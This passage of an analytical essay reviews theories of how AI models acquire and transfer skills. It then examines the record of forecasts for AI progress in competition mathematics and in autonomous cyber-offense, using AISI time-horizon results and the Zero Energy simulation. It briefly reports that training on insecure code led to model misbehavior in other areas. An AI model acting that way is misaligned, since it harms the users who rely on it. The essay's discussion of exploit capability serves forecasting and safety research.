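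As an informal check, Arora and Goyal asked a chatbot for a couple of lines that showed four skills: resolving pronouns, logical reasoning, simple physics and understanding sentiment. It wrote about a man watching a sunset, and counted the sunset as physics. Goyal, Arora and others later turned this exercise into a test called Skill-Mix. The test gives a model several random skills from a list of about 100, along with a topic, and the model must write a short text on that topic using all of the skills. A language model then grades the text.

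With 100 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic, and few of those combinations are likely to appear in any training text. The test's creators reported that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. This result supports the idea that models can combine skills in new ways, but it supports the theory only indirectly, because the theory is about understanding texts, not writing them. The score also depends on how generous the grader is, as the sunset example shows.

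*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds layers to the diagram, so that a model can acquire an advanced skill only after its prerequisites. In the theory, a model learns to combine skills after training on enough texts in which pairs of skills occur together. This is closer to the data-structure experiments described earlier, in which practising single operations did little to improve performance on combined tasks.

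Arora and Goyal divide text into clusters such as mathematics, newspapers and coding, and acknowledge that their theory can't predict how quickly loss will fall within each. Their guarantee also applies only to texts like those in the training data. Even for those texts, a guarantee about 80% of skills doesn't identify the other 20%, which could include every skill needed to exploit a security flaw.

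### Abilities that need every component

A third approach explains sudden abilities by the need to get several things right at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied small diffusion models, which generate images. Each model learned to draw simple figures from a code for shape, colour and size. The basic training set had large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers then asked the model for figures it had never seen, such as a small blue triangle.

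The models learned the familiar figures first, then new figures that differed from a familiar one in one property, then those that differed in two. They learned the small blue triangle late because they had to get its shape, colour and size right together. The researchers scored a figure by multiplying the probabilities that each property was correct.

The same arithmetic could apply to security. Suppose that exploiting a flaw takes four abilities, and that a model succeeds at each independently. It has a 95% chance of understanding the code, a 95% chance of triggering the flaw and a 95% chance of recovering from its mistakes, but only a 10% chance of predicting how the program will arrange its memory. Its overall chance of success is

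0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 8.6%

Perfecting the first three abilities would raise the overall score only to 10%, whereas raising the last one to 90% would raise it to 77%. If exploitation works like this, a model that almost always fails at it may be missing only one component, and someone who saw only the overall score would have little warning of the jump.

Some of the suddenness in the experiment comes from the scoring, as with the emergent abilities discussed earlier. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) provides some evidence that similar jumps have gradual causes. Its models slowly built up internal features during training, with no visible benefit, before they suddenly mastered the whole task. Developers who knew which features to measure might therefore be able to predict a jump.

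Okawa and colleagues also found that models needed much more training to combine rare properties, and that fine-tuning was generally not enough to teach a model a missing ability. They compare their small models to the mice biologists study before people, and warn against applying the results directly to large systems. A commercial image model was similarly uneven. It could draw lizards and goldfish in new colours, but when asked for an unusually coloured panda, it tended to change the lighting or background. The researchers suspect the model had seen pandas in only one colour scheme.

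The researchers designed the figures, so they knew which components each one needed. To apply this theory to security, a developer would need to know the components of each security task and the model's chance of success at each component, and would need some reason to think those chances are independent.

### Transfer measured in units of data

A developer can also measure how much one kind of data helps with another without naming any skills. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on programs in the language Python. They pretrained others on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on Python. They then asked how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained model of the same size. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and found that it followed

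effective data transferred = 19,000 × *F*^0.18 × *N*^0.38

where *F* is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and *N* is the number of weights. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

By the formula, pretraining on ordinary text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw. The measured figure was about 1,000 times, so the formula can be off by a factor of about two. Making the model ten times as large would increase transfer about as much as giving it a hundred times as much Python.

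When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on *F* fell to 0.096. For the same model and amount of Python, the effective data is about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as after pretraining on ordinary text alone. This is less than one might expect, given how similar programming languages are.

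The formula holds only when Python data is scarce. When it was plentiful, small models trained first on text did worse than models trained on Python alone, perhaps because the earlier training had made them less able to adapt. Hernandez and colleagues tested only transfer to Python and measured only loss. They did not know whether the formula would hold for other pairs of subjects or for reinforcement learning.

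*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, based on earlier work:

loss = *E* + (*G* + *A* × *p*^−*a*) × *f*^−*b*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining and *f* is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are constants to fit. The term with *p* shrinks as pretraining continues, but *G* does not. If *G* is large, more pretraining will improve performance on the new task very little, and the developer should collect more fine-tuning examples.

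This approach comes closest to answering the security question. A developer could pretrain models on code, fine-tune them on various amounts of security text, and estimate how much security text the pretraining on code replaced. But this estimate would not predict the result for any other pair of subjects. The experiment would also measure only how well the models predict security text, and a model that predicts descriptions of exploits well may still be unable to build an exploit.

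### Guarantees for a new domain

Learning theorists began studying transfer well before large language models existed. Their best-known result limits how badly a model trained in one domain can do in another. Applied to a yes-or-no question about a piece of code, such as whether it contains a mistake, it has the form

error on security ≤ error on coding + distance between the domains + *λ*

The constant *λ* is the lowest combined error that a single model of the permitted kind could achieve on the two domains. If the model's error on coding is 5%, the distance is 30% and *λ* is 10%, then its error on security is at most 45%. This guarantee is almost useless, because guessing by coin toss gives an error of 50%.

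The guarantee is usually weaker for large neural networks. The distance depends on how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between the two domains. A large network can represent so many functions that two versions of it could probably agree on nearly all the coding examples and disagree on nearly all the security ones. The distance is then close to 100%, and the formula permits any error rate. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) adds that the limit is also loose because it doesn't account for anything a developer does to adapt the model to the new domain.

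The other problem is *λ*, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as impossible to estimate. To know whether one model could do well at both coding and security, we would need the right answers for security, and with those we could test the model instead of forecasting. We can't ignore *λ* even when the domains look alike. The same program could appear in both, but the coding question might be whether it works and the security question whether someone could abuse it. A program can work for honest users and still be unsafe, so the distance could be zero while the right answers differ. Researchers can prove stronger results by assuming that the same input has the same answer in both domains, but that assumption would fail here.

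The distance and *λ* are also the same in both directions, but real transfer may not be. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models with 3 to 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning on either mathematics or chat, and found that transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks was asymmetric. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. The models answered without a long chain of thought, so the result may not apply to reasoning models. The paper recommends training on open-ended prompts for gains in both kinds of task, advice that could not have come from a theory with a single distance between domains.

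Newer theory gives tighter results for reinforcement learning, but not the forecasts developers need. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves generalization bounds that are non-vacuous, meaning that they rule something out. The bounds cover models that act over several steps, such as running code and reading the results. They also extend to a domain other than the one used in training, if a labelled set of problems from the new domain is available.

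If a finished model solves 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen security problems, a standard formula of the type used in that extension lets us be 95% confident that its true success rate on such problems is at least 56%. This helps us interpret the test result, but someone has to train the model and run the test first.

### The problem of listing skills in advance

For the first three theories, the missing input is a list of skills, together with how often the training data uses each one and which tasks need it. Here is an invented part of such a list, for a flaw in which a program goes on using memory it has already released:

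| Skill | Uses per million tokens of coding data | Needed to find the flaw | Needed to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a value through a program | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking when a program releases memory | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting what will fill the released memory | 0.1 | No | Yes |

Suppose a model trains on a trillion tokens of code and needs to use a skill a million times to learn it. It would use the first skill a billion times, the second 10 million times and the third 100,000 times. According to the quantization model, the trained model would learn the first two skills but not the third, so it could find such flaws but could not exploit them until its coding data grew tenfold.

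This resembles the gap between how well Anthropic's models find flaws and how well they exploit them. The resemblance is not evidence for the theory, because anyone who already knows the results can choose skills and frequencies that reproduce them. To test the theory, someone would have to list the skills before seeing which tasks improve together.

People could write the list of skills themselves. Scholars have already named thousands of language skills, but Arora and Goyal think well-trained models have learned many more that nobody has named. What people consider one skill might also be several separate skills inside a model, or part of a more general one. The 18 ADeLe scales are a partial list, but they describe the abilities needed to answer test questions rather than the skills models learn from training text.

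Researchers could instead extract the list of skills from a model, as Michaud and colleagues did when they grouped tokens. Most groups involved predicting the same token, such as a line break, though usually for a consistent reason. Some showed a more abstract skill. The method took so much computation that they ran it only on a model with 19 million weights, and they had to choose the number of groups themselves. A list from a small model would also leave out the skills that only larger models acquire, which are the ones researchers want to forecast.

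*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes a more practical approach called Skill-It, which defines a skill by the data that teaches it and uses the dependencies between skills to choose a mix of training data. This suits a developer who already has a dataset for each skill, but it doesn't help with skills that nobody has thought to collect data for.

Even if someone can list the skills, reinforcement learning makes that list harder to use. Pretraining text is fixed, so one could in principle count how often each skill appears in it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and the skills it practises depend on what it can already do. A forecast would have to predict how the frequency of each skill changes during training.

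### Whether such a theory is possible or necessary

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Michaud also worked on, argues that there is good reason to expect progress. Researchers know a network's design, its data and the rule that updates its weights. They can record every weight at every step and repeat any experiment they can afford, which is rarely possible with a brain or an economy. On this view, the difficulty is that the parts interact in complicated ways, not that anything is hidden. Theory already has some practical uses, such as helping developers choose a large model's training settings from experiments on small ones.

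The paper also compares AI to the steam engine, which engineers built before thermodynamics could explain it. The comparison is encouraging but also suggests a limit. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without predicting the path of any molecule, and the paper predicts that a theory of deep learning will describe similarly broad quantities. Average loss is clearly one of these, but skill at exploiting browser flaws may be too specific. The security question also depends on characterizing the training data, which the paper says has so far "defied simple characterization".

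In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no evidence could refute the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls, because the claim doesn't say which abilities will emerge or when. They attribute this to the lack of good ways to measure cognitive abilities in algorithms. They accept that evidence could refute the separate claim that error falls as a power law of computing power.

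Their objection applies well to general talk of emergence, but less well to the theories described here. The quantization model predicted a relationship between two exponents, and published measurements have counted against that prediction. Okawa and colleagues could predict which figures their models would learn last. These theories become hard to test when applied to abilities whose components nobody has specified, which supports Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's diagnosis.

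A developer might reply that none of this matters much, because small trial runs can answer practical questions without a theory. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a company deciding whether to pay for more data could fine-tune a model on 1%, 10% and all of the data it already has, then see how quickly the results improve. To answer the security question, a developer could test small models of several sizes to see whether transfer from the coding data to security tasks grows with model size.

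This reply is strong because engineers have produced today's models largely by trial and error, and a trial run includes whatever skills the model learns from the data, even those no one can name. For a developer with a fixed recipe and a specific test, trial runs are probably a better guide than any of the five theories.

Trial runs work less well when small models almost never succeed. If a task has six components and a small model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, the model will succeed once in a million attempts, and adding the coding data may make no visible difference. Testing the components separately would solve this, but the developer would again have to know what they are. The number of possible trials also grows quickly with the number of subjects. With 20, there are 380 ways to train on one and test on another, and more than a million combinations to train on together.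 A theory could help a developer decide which of these trials to run.

A trial also shows only the effects that researchers test for. If they had tested only programming, they would have missed the misbehavior in other areas that followed training on insecure code.

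## How forecasts of mathematics and security gains have fared

People can forecast AI progress without a theory by extending a trend or asking those who know the field. If such forecasts were reliable, the lack of a theory would matter less. The longest record of these forecasts is in mathematics, where Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began paying for forecasts of AI test scores in 2021.

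### Competition mathematics

In August and September 2021, Steinhardt asked professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays them according to their accuracy, to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, the set of school competition problems, on which the record was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the best score was about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely.

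The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. But luck doesn't explain why the longer-range forecasts were too low. The same forecasters had predicted a score of just over 50% for June 2025, and models reached it three years early. Steinhardt had found even that prediction surprisingly bold, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

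Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made some of them look too confident. Steinhardt also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety used software without that limit and still gave only about a 25% chance that the record score would be above 50.3% in 2026. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out a precedent for a jump of this size. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

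In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record that June was 69.6%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) places this at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile, and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. These are only two results, but they suggest that people could forecast these scores a year ahead once a large jump had shown them what was possible. The MATH result also depended on the rules, which banned calculators. Soon after the question closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%.

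Steinhardt's reasons were less accurate than his numbers. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He also noted that the MATH record depended on OpenAI releasing GPT-4 and someone fine-tuning it on mathematics. Even in hindsight, he didn't think it was obvious that both would happen. A trend in past scores can't show which subjects a developer will work on next.

A larger test was a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

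| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four, but these are not independent tests, because a better language model raises the scores on all of them. Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from following the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Google's 50.3% result, which came out at about that time, and suggests that the experts may have heard about it before their forecasts were due.

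### Open research problems

There is no comparable record for research mathematics. The best-known figure comes from Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he said on the company's podcast that 80% of the mathematicians in the room at a conference 18 months earlier had thought it impossible for scaled-up language models to solve open research problems. The figure relies on his memory rather than a survey, and his employer benefits from the story. The mathematicians' claim also had no deadline. Some of them might still defend it by arguing that reinforcement learning, rather than scale alone, made the difference.

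People inside OpenAI were surprised too. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Mint that if someone had described the next five years to him in 2021, he would have called it "crazy". We can't score memories as we score forecasts, and people may exaggerate their past doubts when the outcome makes a good story. But Chen's recollection is consistent with the low odds that the tournament's participants gave to an olympiad gold medal, a much easier goal.

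### Task length in security

In security, the main record is AISI's estimate of how fast the time horizon is growing. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

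Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

The rate depends on the period chosen. Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 security tasks, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). If AISI's November estimate gave more weight to older models, the change of period, rather than new progress, may explain some of its revision.

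The measured time horizon also depends on the token budget. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That is a gain of about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at the recent rate. A forecast that doesn't specify a budget could therefore be right or wrong depending on how many tokens the testers allow.

Even a precise forecast can be impossible to score if the test is too easy. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The model therefore beat the trend, but the suite can't measure by how much. Other security tests have the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the co-founder of a security company who said its agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks. Epoch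 AI's combined security score, which put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, partly avoids this problem by pooling many tests.

AISI responded by building harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, had no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). The setup error described earlier made the network easier than AISI intended, so the forecast might have held in a correct test. But The Straits Times reports that AISI found the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow.

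AISI had also been raising its forecasts throughout 2026, and progress still outpaced them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. If a forecaster uses evidence well, upward and downward revisions should balance out over time. AISI's run of upward revisions suggests that it kept adjusting too little, though one year of closely related results can't rule out bad luck. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the same experience in mathematics, telling Mint that things happen faster than you expect even after you allow for the last surprise.

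One official forecast is still unresolved. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that models whose weights anyone can download will probably reach the level of the Astra models in 2027. He gave a date and named the models to match, so people can check the forecast if someone runs comparable tests.

### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress at times. One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2021 contest tested whether models could recognise small pictures altered to fool them. The forecasters expected a record of 70.4% by June 2022, but progress was somewhat slower. Steinhardt's own median forecast for MATH in 2023 was a little too high as well.

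Some bold forecasts have not proved clearly wrong. In a survey around the end of 2024, forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human score on a set of AI research tasks during 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the middle of the year, OpenAI's o4-mini, given a total of 32 hours, had passed the median human expert. It was still short of the best human score, but half the year remained.

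The annual State of AI Report includes a self-graded list of 57 past predictions, 19 of which missed. Most of the misses were errors of timing, and some predictions came too early. For example, one from 2023 said that a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened only later. Few of the predictions seem to concern mathematics or security, so they mainly show that people who follow AI closely can also expect too much too soon.

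The 2022 tournament's results are the least likely to be cherry-picked, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and covered several fields. Its participants underestimated AI but were too optimistic about climate technology, so they had no general habit of underestimating technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. The superforecasters made smaller errors in the same direction.

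The record of mathematics and security forecasts still contains few clear overestimates of AI progress, perhaps partly because tests that AI takes longer than expected to pass rarely make the news.

### Trends, new domains and transfer

Most of these forecasts were about how far a score would rise within one domain. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median forecast was more accurate, but not enough to beat the trend algorithm. This is a good argument for starting with the trend, but it is weaker for AI because the comparison covered 38 questions from all fields. The algorithms also did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

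Forecasters also need enough past results to extend a trend. In 2021, the only published MATH results seem to have come from two models, both of which scored very low. The more successful forecasters had better information. Steinhardt made his 2022 forecasts just after a large jump in scores and looked only a year ahead, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming score from smaller models that it had trained in the same way. AISI had results from several models and predicted the direction of progress correctly, but underestimated its speed.

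There is much less evidence on whether anyone can predict which domain will improve next, because forecasters usually answer questions that someone else chose. In the tournament, both groups considered the olympiad gold medal the least likely of the four AI outcomes, which suggests they did not expect mathematics to lead. But the odds also depended on how high each target was. Mint says people had recently thought mathematics would be one of the last fields AI would transform. None of the forecasts described here identified exploiting software flaws as the next skill to improve sharply.

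In 2025, Jason Wei published his verifier's law, which holds that AI improves first in domains where answers can be checked. Reasoning models had already made large gains in competition mathematics and coding by then, so the law explained those gains after the fact. It did precede the research results and the leap in security of 2026, and it deserves some credit for anticipating them. But Wei didn't say which checkable skills would improve first, or when, so his law would have fitted equally well if models had mastered reading clock faces first and security years later. Andrej Karpathy did apply the idea to finding security flaws, but in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

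There is almost no evidence on how well transfer can be predicted. The closest case is from 2022, when Steinhardt expected MMLU scores to rise through general improvements in language models, without training aimed at the test. He was right. GPT-4 set the 2023 record with a few worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. But his forecast was about broad progress, not about how training on one subject affects performance on another.

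Bubeck expects progress in mathematics to spread to biology and materials science, which is closer to a forecast of transfer but has no number or deadline. OpenAI could make it testable by choosing a set of biology tasks, keeping them and similar tasks out of training, and publishing how much it expects additional mathematics training to improve a model's results on them, compared with a copy of the model that doesn't get that training. No developer appears to have published a forecast like this.
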